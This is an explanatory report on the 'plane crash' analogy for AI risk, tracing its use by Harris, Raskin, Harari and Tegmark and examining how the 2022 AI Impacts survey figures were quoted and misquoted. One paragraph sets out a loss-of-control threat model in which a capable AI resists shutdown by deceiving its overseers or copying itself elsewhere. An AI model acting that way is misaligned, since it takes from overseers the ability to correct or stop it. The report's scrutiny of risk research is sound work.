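# The plane-crash analogy for AI risk and the survey figures behind it

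## What is the plane analogy, and where did it come from?

The plane analogy is an argument for caution about artificial intelligence (AI). It compares developing advanced AI to boarding a plane after half of its engineers have given it a 10% chance of crashing. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin popularized the comparison in the spring of 2023 with their talk *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). They told their audience that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because we cannot control AI. They then asked whether you would board a plane if half the engineers who made it gave it a 10% chance that "everybody goes down", and near the end of the talk they answered that you would not. The figure for AI researchers came from the 2022 edition of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among machine-learning researchers.

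Neither speaker came from an AI laboratory. Harris is a former design ethicist at Google, and many viewers know him from *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary on the harms of social media. The Milken Institute's profile *Tristan Harris* lists him as a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that wants technology to serve humanity's interests. Raskin, the other co-founder, once headed user experience at Mozilla, according to DWeb Camp (2023). In *The AI Dilemma*, a later account of the talk and its effects, the Center wrote that people inside the AI industry had approached it with their worries. In the talk, Harris and Raskin were passing on what they had heard from engineers.

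The analogy is older than the debate about chatbots. In September 2017 the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan used it to explain a 5% risk of catastrophic warming. In Robert Monroe's report *New Climate Risk Classification Created to Account for Potential “Existential” Threats*, he said people might dismiss 5% as small, so he restated it as a one-in-20 chance that your next flight will crash. He said we would refuse to board that plane, yet we are willing to send our children and grandchildren on it. Andy Murdock, writing for the University of California's newsroom, quoted a harsher wording, in which we have already strapped the grandchildren in. Harris and Raskin may well have come up with the analogy independently. Their number comes from an opinion poll, whereas Ramanathan's came from an analysis of warming scenarios, and their passenger is "you", an adult who can still choose not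 to board.

### The talk and its dates

The familiar recording of the talk was made at a private gathering in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, shortly before OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, according to Harris and Raskin's web page for the talk. Other sources give dates ranging from March to May. The speakers mention that Facebook had released a language model 13 days earlier, which fits the 9 March date, since Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced its LLaMA model on 24 February.

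The San Francisco presentation was probably not the first. The Center for Humane Technology wrote in the notes to its podcast *The AI Dilemma* (2023) that it had presented the slides to heads of institutions and media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The Daily Beast's hostile article *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* reports that more than a hundred guests attended the New York event, and reproduces a 2 March post by one of them, the *Wired* journalist Steven Levy. If his post was about that event, the New York presentation took place at least a week before the San Francisco one. The San Francisco recording is still the earliest dated source for the plane wording.

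The same article places the talk a month after a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development. That cannot be right, because the article also says Harris published an essay in the *New York Times* some weeks after the talk, and the essay appeared on 24 March.

The online release came in stages, starting with the Center's podcast version on 24 March. By 31 March, Boing Boing's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) was recommending the talk, with a warning that a few weeks of progress had already dated parts of it. The official video followed on 5 April, under the title *The A.I. Dilemma - March 9, 2023*. The Center's web page also gives 9 March as the publication date, although only the guests in the room could have heard the talk then. Harris and Raskin gave the talk again in May at the Summit at Sea conference, and that recording circulates under nearly the same name. The Center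 later counted 3.6 million views.

### From the stage to the New York Times

The plane analogy reached television audiences before most people could hear the talk, through an interview Harris and Raskin gave to Lester Holt of NBC Nightly News. TheWrap's *‘The Social Dilemma’ Contributors Warn NBC News’ Lester Holt* announced the interview for a Wednesday. WilliamKiely (2023) posted the text in *Transcript* on Thursday 23 March, which dates the broadcast to 22 March.

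Holt told viewers that nearly half of the researchers in a recent survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. When he asked Raskin for his own view, Raskin said, "I don't know!" Holt found that scary, and Raskin answered with the plane analogy. "Leave me at the gate!" said Holt. Raskin could make his point without defending the 10% or offering a number of his own, because a passenger who hears that half the engineers are worried can decide not to fly without knowing anything about engines.

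Two days later, Harris and Raskin used the analogy to open a *New York Times* essay they wrote with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) puts the question in its first paragraph and the survey in its second, which ends with the technology companies. Steve Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*, covered the essay in *Fortune* the same day. The Daily Beast reported that the academic Noah Giansiracusa called the analogy "wildly misleading". Prominent journalists such as Anne Applebaum and Mehdi Hasan shared the essay.

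Across these two weeks the picture stayed recognisable while its parts moved.

| | Talk, 9 March | NBC, 22 March | *Times* essay, 24 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the figure | AI researchers | AI researchers | More than 700 "top academics and researchers" behind leading AI companies |
| How many of them | Half | Nearly half | Half |
| Disaster in the survey | Extinction, from inability to control AI | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | Extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" |
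| Disaster on the plane | Everybody goes down | A crash that kills everyone | A crash that kills you and everyone else |
| Who puts people aboard | Companies in a for-profit race | Absent from the plane exchange | Technology companies in a race |

On stage, "AI researchers" immediately became "the engineers who make the plane", though the two groups need not overlap much. The engineers in the story built the plane at the gate, while an AI researcher who works on robot arms or medical images had no hand in ChatGPT. The essay links the respondents to the leading companies, which makes the comparison much stronger if that description is accurate. Its accuracy depends on whom AI Impacts questioned.

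The meaning of the crash also changed. In the talk, it meant extinction caused by our inability to control AI. The essay dropped that cause and added disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, which could happen without anyone dying. But the plane crash in the essay's first paragraph still kills everyone aboard. In the analogy, a researcher who expects people to live on under the rule of machines therefore corresponds to an engineer who predicts a fatal crash.

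The claim about a race is an addition to the basic comparison, since airlines don't ordinarily rush passengers onto a plane of doubtful safety to beat their rivals. Harris and Raskin had made the claim in San Francisco before the *Times* essay, saying that companies were in a "for-profit race to onboard humanity onto that plane" and objecting to a world in which five people at five companies make that decision. In the essay, the claim comes directly after the survey figure and shifts responsibility from the passenger to the companies, because the passenger's choice about boarding hardly matters once companies are putting "all of humanity" aboard.

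### A figure about extinction in a talk about something else

Harris and Raskin began with extinction, but then told their audience that they had not come to discuss the "AGI apocalypse". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or outdoes people across a broad range of tasks. By the apocalypse, they meant the familiar story in which such a system starts to improve itself and then grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. For example, someone asks to be the richest person alive, and the AI kills everyone else. They called this a real concern, but repeated later in the talk that it was not their subject.

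They then described dangers other than extinction, including fraud with cloned voices, automated hacking and blackmail, chatbots that compete for intimacy with their users, and a public that can no longer tell a real recording from a fake. They showed a chatbot inside Snapchat giving romantic advice to a user who posed as a 13-year-old with a much older boyfriend. Researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction don't measure how likely these other dangers are.

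The speakers' remedy also fits the nearer dangers better. They asked companies to slow the public release of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but said they did not want to stop research. Slower release would help against voice fraud and unsafe chatbots. It would do less about a system that escapes control, which could happen in a laboratory before public release. In the talk, boarding means public release, while the crash would come mostly from systems that nobody had yet built. The speakers can reply that if the people who make a technology think it might kill everyone, that is a reason to test it before release, whatever the particular failure might be. They pointed out that we already expect such tests of drugs and aircraft.

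The survey figure matches the fear more closely in the *Times* essay. Harari and colleagues worried mainly that AI's mastery of language could let it shape stories, laws and religions until people live inside illusions it creates, "without shooting anyone". The survey wording they quoted covers this kind of disempowerment.

### What the terms mean

The number in the analogy is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone with a 10% credence in disaster thinks it about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. The number isn't based on a count of past cases, because no one has observed other civilisations building advanced AI.

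"Half of researchers gave 10% or more" is a statement about the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five researchers answer 0%, 2%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the median is 10% and three of the five gave at least that much, but the average is 18.4%. A median of 10% can hide a large group who see almost no danger and a few who expect the worst. The plane analogy leaves out what the other half of the engineers think. If they all put the chance of a crash at zero, the average of all the engineers' answers would still be 5%. The analogy also changes the survey's "10% or greater" to exactly 10%, which makes it slightly milder than the survey's figure.

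Disempowerment needs a separate term from extinction because the future could be terrible even if humanity survives. Paul Christiano (2023) distinguished the two in *My views on “doom”* because he saw a good chance of bad futures in which AI systems take over but humans do not go extinct. Two people who agree entirely about what AI will do can still give different probabilities if one is estimating extinction and the other loss of control.

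Many people group all this under the informal name p(doom), a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected some of the best-known figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts it above 10% within the next decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These figures aren't directly comparable, because only Hubinger's has a deadline and the outcome Amodei described need not involve extinction. Axios noted that people inside an AI lab may use a p(doom) of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear a safety warning. The article illustrated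 this gap with an imaginary safety chief at Boeing.

Developers could lose control of a modern AI system because they do not write its behaviour line by line. They train it on examples and feedback, and they cannot yet reliably tell what goals, if any, the training has produced. A system might therefore behave well in every test and still pursue something its makers never intended. If the system is weak, they can switch it off. But a capable system could resist shutdown, for instance by deceiving its overseers or copying itself elsewhere, because shutdown would keep it from reaching almost any goal. The danger grows if AI begins to improve AI faster than people can follow. Alignment is the work of making a system's goals match what people intend. Christiano, who used to lead that work at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that without "more robust alignment" he expects humanity to permanently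 lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Researchers who doubt any step of this argument will give a lower estimate of the risk.

### The argument, step by step

Spelled out, the plane analogy makes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Informed people give advanced AI a 10% chance of causing a disaster for all of humanity.
2. Nobody would accept a 10% chance of a crash on a plane.
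3. Developing advanced AI is like boarding that plane in the respects that matter.
4. So we should not proceed with AI as we are doing now.

Several later questions test the factual claim that informed people give a 10% chance: what the 2022 survey asked and what researchers answered, whether the speakers and their critics read it correctly, and whether the respondents speak for their field. The argument still works if the figure is somewhat too high, because few people would board even at 1%. If a critic showed that the true median is 5%, that would correct the record but do little to weaken the conclusion. Showing that the respondents had no real basis for any number would weaken it far more, which is why it matters whether a researcher's 10% is like an aircraft engineer's 10%.

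Almost everyone would agree that passengers would refuse to fly. Their reasons matter, because the refusal shows what people should do only if it is sensible. On an ordinary trip it clearly is, since the traveller avoids the risk of death by missing a holiday or a meeting and can stay safely in the departure lounge. The comparison with Russian roulette tests how much the refusal depends on the image used and on what a person might gain by taking the risk.

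The analogy depends mostly on the claim that developing AI is like boarding a plane. A passenger decides only for themselves and can choose not to fly, but nobody can opt out of living in a world with advanced AI. Most of the people who would be harmed in a disaster are not the ones deciding whether to develop the technology. Not developing it may also be dangerous, if others do so anyway or if people badly need its benefits.

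The conclusion is loose because "as we are doing now" rules out the present course without specifying an alternative. In the talk, Harris and Raskin wanted slower public release while research continued. In the essay, Harari and colleagues wanted to "buy time" for institutions to catch up, and Mollman observed that they proposed no particular regulation or law. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence can use the same analogy. After testing each premise, this report considers how much of that range the analogy can support.

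## What did the 2022 survey ask, and what did researchers answer?

In the plane analogy, the aircraft engineers stand for researchers who published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts randomly divided these researchers between its own survey and another team's, then emailed everyone in its share whose address it could find, about 4,271 people. It received 738 responses between 12 June and 3 August 2022, a response rate of 17%, according to its results page, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The survey closed before ChatGPT came out that November, so the respondents were not reacting to it.

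AI Impacts estimated that its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) would take about 15 minutes, warned respondents that many questions were very uncertain, and asked for their "current best guesses". A respondent might be asked to predict when a machine could fold laundry or replace a surgeon, how much slower AI would have advanced with half the funding, and how likely AI was to end humanity.

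Nobody could have answered the whole list in that time, so AI Impacts gave each person a random selection. Everyone was due to get the outcomes question. Only some people got a question about extinction, either the general question or the control question, but not both. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report 559 answers to the outcomes question, 149 to the general question and 162 to the control question.

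Only 162 of the 738 respondents answered the control question about extinction, but most of the others never saw it. Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it, so fewer than 20 can have seen this one and skipped it. The rest had either been given different questions or quit the survey earlier, as 27% of respondents did at some point. Readers in 2022 couldn't easily tell this, because the results page didn't give the number of answers to each of these questions. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, later called the 2022 write-up "terse" and suggested that this had contributed to misunderstandings.

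### The outcomes question

For the outcomes question, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told them to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone chose to use them, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is part of the job. It then asked how positive or negative they expected the overall impact on humanity to be "in the long run". Respondents answered by dividing 100% among five outcomes.

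| Outcome | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 24% | 27% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% | 14% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 14% | 9% |

The 2022 means add up to 100%, apart from rounding, but the medians add up to only 60%. Each median is the middle answer for one outcome, and different researchers may have given the middle answers for "extremely good" and "extremely bad". There may be no researcher whose answers match all the medians.

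On average, respondents put half of their probability on good outcomes and 31% on bad ones, but they disagreed a great deal. Of the respondents, 48% gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 10%, while 25% gave it zero. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin, 2023), an article critical of the plane analogy, reports that 50 of the 559 respondents thought an extremely bad outcome at least as likely as not, and 110 thought the same of an extremely good one.

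The zeros are hard to interpret. Taken literally, a zero means the respondent is certain that the machines will not bring about an extremely bad outcome, which is a strong claim about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Some researchers may believe it. But all five boxes on the form started at 0%, with a running total underneath, so a respondent who had spread 100% over the first four outcomes could move on without touching the fifth. Others may have rounded down from 1%. The share at 10% or more doesn't have this problem, because those respondents had to type in a number.

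### How 5%, 14% and "nearly half" describe one group

From this one question a speaker could report that the typical researcher puts the risk of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, that researchers put it at 14% on average, or that nearly half of them put it at 10% or more. All three are correct. A group of ten invented researchers shows how they fit together. Suppose they give these answers, in order:

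0%, 0%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 70%

The median of the ten answers is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth, which is 5%. The answers add up to 140, so the mean is 14%. Four of the ten people said 10% or more, which is as close to 48% as a group of ten can get without changing the median.

The mean is so much higher because one person said 70%, which is half of the total. Without that answer, the mean of the other nine would be just under 8%. High answers also raised the mean in the real survey, though less drastically. The 50 people who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance were 9% of respondents, but their answers accounted for nearly a third of the 14% mean, if not more.

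Extreme answers have little effect on the median. If the most worried person in the invented group had said 20% instead of 70%, the mean would have been 9% and the median would still have been 5%. The 2016 edition of the survey had the same mean and median for "extremely bad". By 2022 the mean had risen to 14% while the median was still 5%, so someone who followed only the median would have concluded that nothing had changed.

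However, a few changed answers near the middle can move the median a lot. If the two invented researchers who said 5% had said 10%, the median would double to 10%, while the mean would rise by only one point, to 15%. People tend to answer these questions in round numbers, so there are usually many answers at 5% and 10% and few in between, and the median jumps from one to the other. In the outcomes question, if about a dozen more of the 559 respondents had said 10% instead of 5%, AI Impacts would have reported a median of 10%.

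The statement "nearly half said 10% or more" is therefore a more stable summary of the answers than either median, though it doesn't distinguish an answer of 10% from one of 90%. The plane analogy relies on this kind of statement.

### The two extinction questions

In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022), who led the survey for AI Impacts, explained that "extremely bad" in the outcomes question had come to seem ambiguous. Extinction was only an example, and a respondent might also have been thinking of a lasting worldwide dictatorship or a ruined economy. Grace therefore added two questions that name the disaster.

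For the general question, AI Impacts asked what probability respondents put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment ...". The median answer was 5%. The control question was identical except that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" replaced "future AI advances", and its median answer was 10%.

Grace thought the size of both numbers was the most interesting thing about them, because it suggested that people who answered "extremely bad" to the older question were not just using strong language for lesser disasters. This seems a fair reading, since the results were so close. But the new wording combines extinction with disempowerment, so none of the three questions asks only about the chance that everyone dies.

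The control question is the one that matches the talk by Harris and Raskin. Its median answer was twice as high as the general question's, which is odd because loss of control is only one way AI could bring about the disaster in the general question. Terrorists might use a perfectly obedient AI system to design a virus, for example. Someone who gives 6% to loss of control and a separate 3% to deliberate misuse should answer 6% to the control question and 9% to the general one. Nobody can consistently give the control question the higher number, because every case that counts towards it also counts towards the general question.

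No individual respondent made this mistake, since nobody answered both questions. The first explanation AI Impacts gave is noise, since the questions went to different random groups, which might have happened to hold different views. Grace added that the median lies close to the divide between 5% and 10%, where a few answers can double it, as with the ten invented researchers. If 48% of one group and 51% of the other had said 10% or more, the medians could easily have been 5% and 10%. For groups of 149 and 162 people, the standard error of the difference between such shares is about 5.7 percentage points, so a three-point gap would be unremarkable.

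The second explanation is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. It can make a specific story seem more probable than the broader category it belongs to. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than a thousand people. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and gave a higher figure. Machines escaping human control is also a familiar story, while the phrase "future AI advances" brings nothing particular to mind.

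Some respondents may also have misread the control question. A hurried reader could have estimated how likely a disaster would be if humans turned out to be unable to control AI, and that probability could reasonably be much higher.

Chance alone would be enough to explain the mismatch. The larger 2023 edition doesn't settle the matter. In that survey, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more on the general question and 51% did on the control question, a gap in the same direction but still small enough to be chance. The two medians may reflect nearly identical spreads of opinion, so they don't show that researchers think loss of control is twice as dangerous as AI in general, or that a speaker who quotes 10% has doubled the real figure.

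### How precise is "half"?

The reported median of 10% means that at least half of the people who answered the control question said 10% or more. Sundin gives the count as 81 of 162, exactly half, which doesn't quite fit that median. The median of 162 answers is the midpoint between the 81st and the 82nd, so if 81 people had answered below 10%, the median would normally be below 10% too. One of the two figures is probably slightly off, so "about half" is the safest description.

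A sample of 162 people can only give an approximate picture of a larger group. If *p* is the share of people who gave a certain answer and *n* is the number who answered, the standard error, which measures how much the share would typically vary from one random sample to another, is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162) ≈ 0.039

or about 3.9 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is about 7.7 points here. If the 162 were a random sample of a larger group of researchers, the share of that group who would say 10% or more probably lies between 42% and 58%. The outcomes question had more answers, so its interval is narrower, at about 4 points either way, and runs from 44% to 52%.

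The plane analogy still holds with this much uncertainty, since a passenger who refuses to board when half of the engineers are worried would be unlikely to board at 42%. There is also little point in arguing over "half" or "nearly half", because the interval is compatible with both.

But the calculation accounts only for random sampling error. It treats the 162 respondents as a random sample, and although AI Impacts chose at random whom to invite and who got which question, it could not choose who replied. About five in six of those invited did not. If they are more or less worried than the people who answered, the true share could lie well outside the interval, and collecting more answers in the same way would not help. Assessing this problem, called non-response bias, requires a different kind of evidence.

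The interval also leaves out the effect of wording, which can be large. AI Impacts asked in two equivalent ways when machines would outdo people at every task. It asked some respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and others how probable it was within a given number of years. Grace reports that the first group's combined forecast put a 50% chance 29 years away, and the second group's put it 46 years away. AI Impacts did not test the extinction questions this way in 2022, so nobody knows how much a different phrasing would have changed the 10% figure.

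The interval describes how well the survey measured what researchers believe. It doesn't measure the danger itself, since researchers could all believe the same thing and be wrong.

### A crash with no date

AI Impacts set no deadline in any of the three questions. A researcher who expected disaster by 2040 and one who was thinking of the year 2500 could both have answered 10%. AI Impacts specified "the long run" for the outcomes question and gave no period for the extinction questions. In 2023, it added a version with a 100-year limit.

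Many respondents probably had a distant future in mind. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059, if science continued without major disruption. If the danger becomes serious only then, much of the risk was more than a generation away. A 10% risk comes to about 0.1% a year if spread evenly over a century, or about 1% a year over a decade. The airline passenger in the analogy faces the entire 10% within a few hours. The missing deadline matters less in Ramanathan's older version of the analogy, in which the passengers are our grandchildren, than in a version that asks whether "you" would board.

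In the outcomes question, respondents gave the chance of an extremely bad result on the assumption that the machines come to exist. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that they ever will, and a 10% chance that they would then lead to catastrophe, should answer 10%, even though they put the overall risk from such machines at 6%. The two extinction questions contain no such assumption, so respondents had to allow for the possibility that nobody ever builds a dangerous system.

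In the analogy, the plane already exists. The closest survey question in that respect is the one about outcomes, which takes the machines' existence as given, although its worst category is vaguer than a crash.

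## Did the speakers and their critics read the survey correctly?

The television news anchor Lester Holt gave the most accurate public description of the survey, drawing on its outcomes question. According to the transcript *Video Link*, he told NBC viewers in March 2023 that nearly half of the researchers in a recent survey saw at least a 10% chance that AI "could eventually result in an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This closely follows AI Impacts' wording, with "eventually" for "in the long run" and "like human extinction" for "e.g. human extinction". "Nearly half" refers to the 48% who gave that outcome a chance of 10% or more.

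The people who built an argument on the survey used it more loosely. Harris and Raskin quoted it on stage, and Harari and colleagues quoted it in the *New York Times*. A month later the physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, used it in *Time*. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), he replaced the plane with an asteroid. He asked readers to suppose that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, then wrote that half of AI researchers give AI the same chance.

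| Statement | Question it matches | Group it names | Outcome it names | What is right | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and Raskin, talk | Control question | Half of AI researchers | Extinction, from our inability to control AI | The share, the 10% and the cause | Respondents become all AI researchers; disempowerment is missing |
| Harari and colleagues, *Times* essay | Wording close to the general question, figure from the control question | Half of over 700 "top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | The full outcome | The total for the whole survey stands beside one question's result; the description of the group is wrong |
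| NBC report, in *Video Link* | Outcomes question | Nearly half of the AI researchers in a survey | An extremely bad outcome, like extinction | The share, the outcome and the long time span | The assumption that the machines will exist is missing |
| Tegmark, *Time* article | Wording close to the general question, figure probably from the control question | Half of AI researchers | Extinction | The 10% threshold | Respondents become all AI researchers; disempowerment is missing; the general question had a median of 5% |

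Tegmark linked to AI Impacts' results page, as did Harari and his colleagues. Harris and Raskin listed it first among the citations in the description of their official video. A reader who followed the link could find the exact questions in a few minutes.

### Who were the researchers?

"Half of AI researchers" is a claim about the whole field, and Tegmark strengthened it later in his article to "half of all AI researchers". Only 17% of the authors AI Impacts invited replied, and the speakers did not address whether the rest hold similar views. They could have avoided the problem by writing "respondents".

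Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence altogether, report the result carefully on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the site, gives the figure as "48 percent of respondents" and describes the outcome as "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". But it wrongly calls the group "738 attendees" of the two conferences. AI Impacts wrote to people whose papers the conferences had accepted, and people can attend without an accepted paper. The 48% is a share of the 559 people who answered that question, rather than of all 738.

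Harari and colleagues made a bigger mistake of the same kind. They told readers that "over 700" people took part in the survey and that half of those surveyed gave a 10% or greater chance of extinction or disempowerment. A reader would take this to mean that at least 350 researchers gave that answer. Only 162 people answered the control question, and about 81 of them gave 10% or more, so the essay makes that group look more than four times as large as it was. Harari and colleagues could have cited about 268 of 559 people from the outcomes question, but their phrase about disempowerment appears only in the two extinction questions.

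They also described the respondents as the people "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". AI Impacts did not select anyone by employer. On its results page, it thanks more than a hundred participants by name. A few fit the description, such as Julian Schrittwieser, then at DeepMind, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. The same list includes Hajime Asama, a roboticist at the University of Tokyo, and Moira Dillon, a psychologist at New York University who studies how infants and children think.

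This is the essay's most damaging error for the plane analogy. If most respondents had no part in building the leading companies' models, their 10% figure may still be worth considering, but it is the opinion of people in the same profession as the builders.

### What counts as a crash?

Harris and Raskin, like Tegmark, mentioned only extinction. AI Impacts had asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and nobody knows how the respondents divided their probability between the two.

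The missing words could change the result substantially. Suppose a researcher answered 10% but meant a 5% chance that everyone dies and a 5% chance that people survive under the rule of machines. Harris and Raskin would count this person among those who see at least a 10% chance of extinction, though the researcher put extinction at only 5%. People like round numbers, so many of the respondents at or above the threshold probably answered exactly 10%. Any of them who assigned even one percentage point to disempowerment would fall below the threshold for extinction alone. The share of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of extinction alone cannot be higher than the share AI Impacts reported, and it may be much lower.

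In AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ, Grace acknowledged that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead, partly because people may imagine different causes when they hear "extinction" than when they hear "disempowerment". Some respondents had mentioned dangers other than extinction in their written comments, and Grace's impression was that AI researchers commonly worry more about those than about extinction.

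Harris went further when he promoted the talk on Twitter. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about panics over technology, reported that he posted a picture of a crashed airplane with the message "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES", although AI Impacts had not asked about the chance that everyone dies.

The shortcut was also unnecessary, because Tegmark could have quoted the survey in full without weakening his case. Few listeners would dismiss a 10% chance of humanity permanently losing control of its future. He clearly takes such disempowerment seriously, since later in the same article he asks whether it would be progress to "lose control over our human destiny like factory-farmed cows".

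### Did the speakers pick the scariest question?

Mathias Sundin, who writes for the optimistic news site Warp News, accused the speakers of choosing the question "where the risk assessment is twice as high". The question about our inability to control AI did have a median of 10%, against 5% for each of the others. But Harris and Raskin named that cause, so their sentence matches the question they used.

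Tegmark wrote about AI causing human extinction without specifying how. His claim is closer to the general question, but the answers to that question don't support it. The median of the 149 answers, the 75th in order, was 5%, so at most 74 people, just under half, can have given a higher figure. The real number could be well below 74. It would be correct to say that at least half of those who answered the general question gave 5% or more.

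Sundin's accusation is weaker than it looks because the speakers quoted the share of people who said 10% or more, not the median. That share was about 50% on the control question and 48% on the outcomes question. Choosing the control question therefore doubles the median but raises the share by only about two percentage points. Harris and Raskin could have used the outcomes question, said "nearly half" and kept the rest of the plane analogy. NBC did almost exactly this while Raskin was sitting beside Harris.

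The speakers left out the survey's optimistic results. Sundin pointed out that respondents to the outcomes question gave extremely good results an average probability of 24% and extremely bad ones 14%. An audience that hears only about extinction may think the field is full of pessimists, when many of the people who gave disaster a 10% chance probably also expected AI to do more good than harm. The omission doesn't make the quoted figure wrong, but a passenger would also want to know the chance of a good outcome, and the engineers in the plane analogy report only the chance of a crash.

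Sundin then made a comparable mistake in the other direction. In the summary at the top of his fact-check, he wrote that "twice as many believed in a good outcome than a bad one". He was comparing the 110 people who gave an *extremely* good outcome at least a 50% chance with the 50 who gave an extremely bad one at least that much. Together they make up less than 30% of the 559 respondents. Most of the others spread their probability so widely that neither extreme reached 50%, so it makes little sense to say that they "believed in" either. He also offered a mock headline in which researchers see a 50% chance that AI leads to paradise. It works as the parody of the speakers' methods he intended, because it reaches 50% only by counting merely "on balance good" outcomes as paradise.

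### The "4 percent" mistake

The best-known objection to the survey figure is that hardly anyone answered the question. Sundin made this claim in an article on 9 May 2023, and the next day the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge recommended it as "Worth reading". AI Impacts had contacted 4,271 people, and 162 of them answered the control question, so Sundin concluded that the question had a response rate of 4%. He added that only 22% of the 738 participants answered it, which he also called low.

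A response rate is the number of people who answered a question divided by the number who were asked it. Suppose 1,000 museum visitors agree to fill in a questionnaire, and the museum asks 250 of them, chosen at random, a question about parking. If 240 answer, the response rate for that question is 96%. Dividing 240 by 1,000 instead gives 24%, which is low because the museum asked only a quarter of the visitors about parking.

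According to the AI Impacts FAQ, most questions in the 2023 edition of the survey went to between 5% and 50% of respondents, and an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts divided up the questions in the same way for the edition with 738 respondents, so most of them never saw the control question. Over 90% of those who saw it answered.

A fairer estimate for the control question starts from the survey's overall response rate of 17%. About 27% of the people who began the 2022 survey quit before the end. On the harshest assumption, all of them quit before they reached the extinction questions, and a tenth of the people who saw the control question then skipped it. The rate would be

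17.3% × 0.73 × 0.90 ≈ 11%

The true response rate is between 11% and 17%. That is low enough to leave real doubt about whether the people who never replied hold the same views as those who did, but even 11% is nearly three times what Sundin reported.

The difference matters because the two figures suggest different problems. Chance decided who received the control question, so the people who saw it should resemble everyone else who had got that far in the survey. If 96% of researchers had instead seen a question about extinction and declined to answer, one might suspect that the unworried majority found it silly and only the alarmed minority filled it in, which would make the result nearly worthless. Having only 162 answers does make the result less precise, but the margin of about eight percentage points either way already allows for that.

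The critics had some excuse, since AI Impacts' results page mentioned "a subset of participants" without giving its size. Sundin thanked a helper for calculating some of his numbers, and Weiss-Blatt used the anonymised data released by AI Impacts. In a spreadsheet of answers, an empty cell can mean either that a person skipped the question or that they never saw it.

The Daily Beast repeated the mistake with a different number. It wrote that only 3% of the 4,271 experts, and 20% of respondents, "answered the question at all". Those percentages fit the 149 answers to the general question, but the claim it was criticising came from the control question. Weiss-Blatt was more careful in Techdirt, giving similar percentages (20% and 22% of the 738 respondents) without calling them response rates, and noting that a much smaller share of people "were asked" about extinction.

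### 81 people and half a profession

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, also checked the claim on her blog, and both Sundin and Weiss-Blatt referred their readers to her. Techdirt quotes her as writing that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher". Weiss-Blatt objected to presenting 81 people as half of all AI researchers, who number in the hundreds of thousands.

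Mitchell's figure of 81 is a useful correction to the *Times* essay, whose readers would have imagined several hundred. But it should be compared only with the total of 162. It would be misleading to present it as 11% of the 738 people who took the survey or 2% of the 4,271 who were invited.

The size of the profession is a poor objection, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its own size. Pollsters routinely estimate the views of millions of voters from a thousand interviews. With 162 answers, the margin of error would be about 7.6 points for a population of 10,000 researchers and 7.7 for a population of a million. A sample that leans one way, however, could ruin the estimate. Sundin raised this problem when he called the sample unrepresentative, and Weiss-Blatt did so by pointing out that authors at two conferences are not the whole AI community. They were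 right about this, and the margin of error does not account for it.

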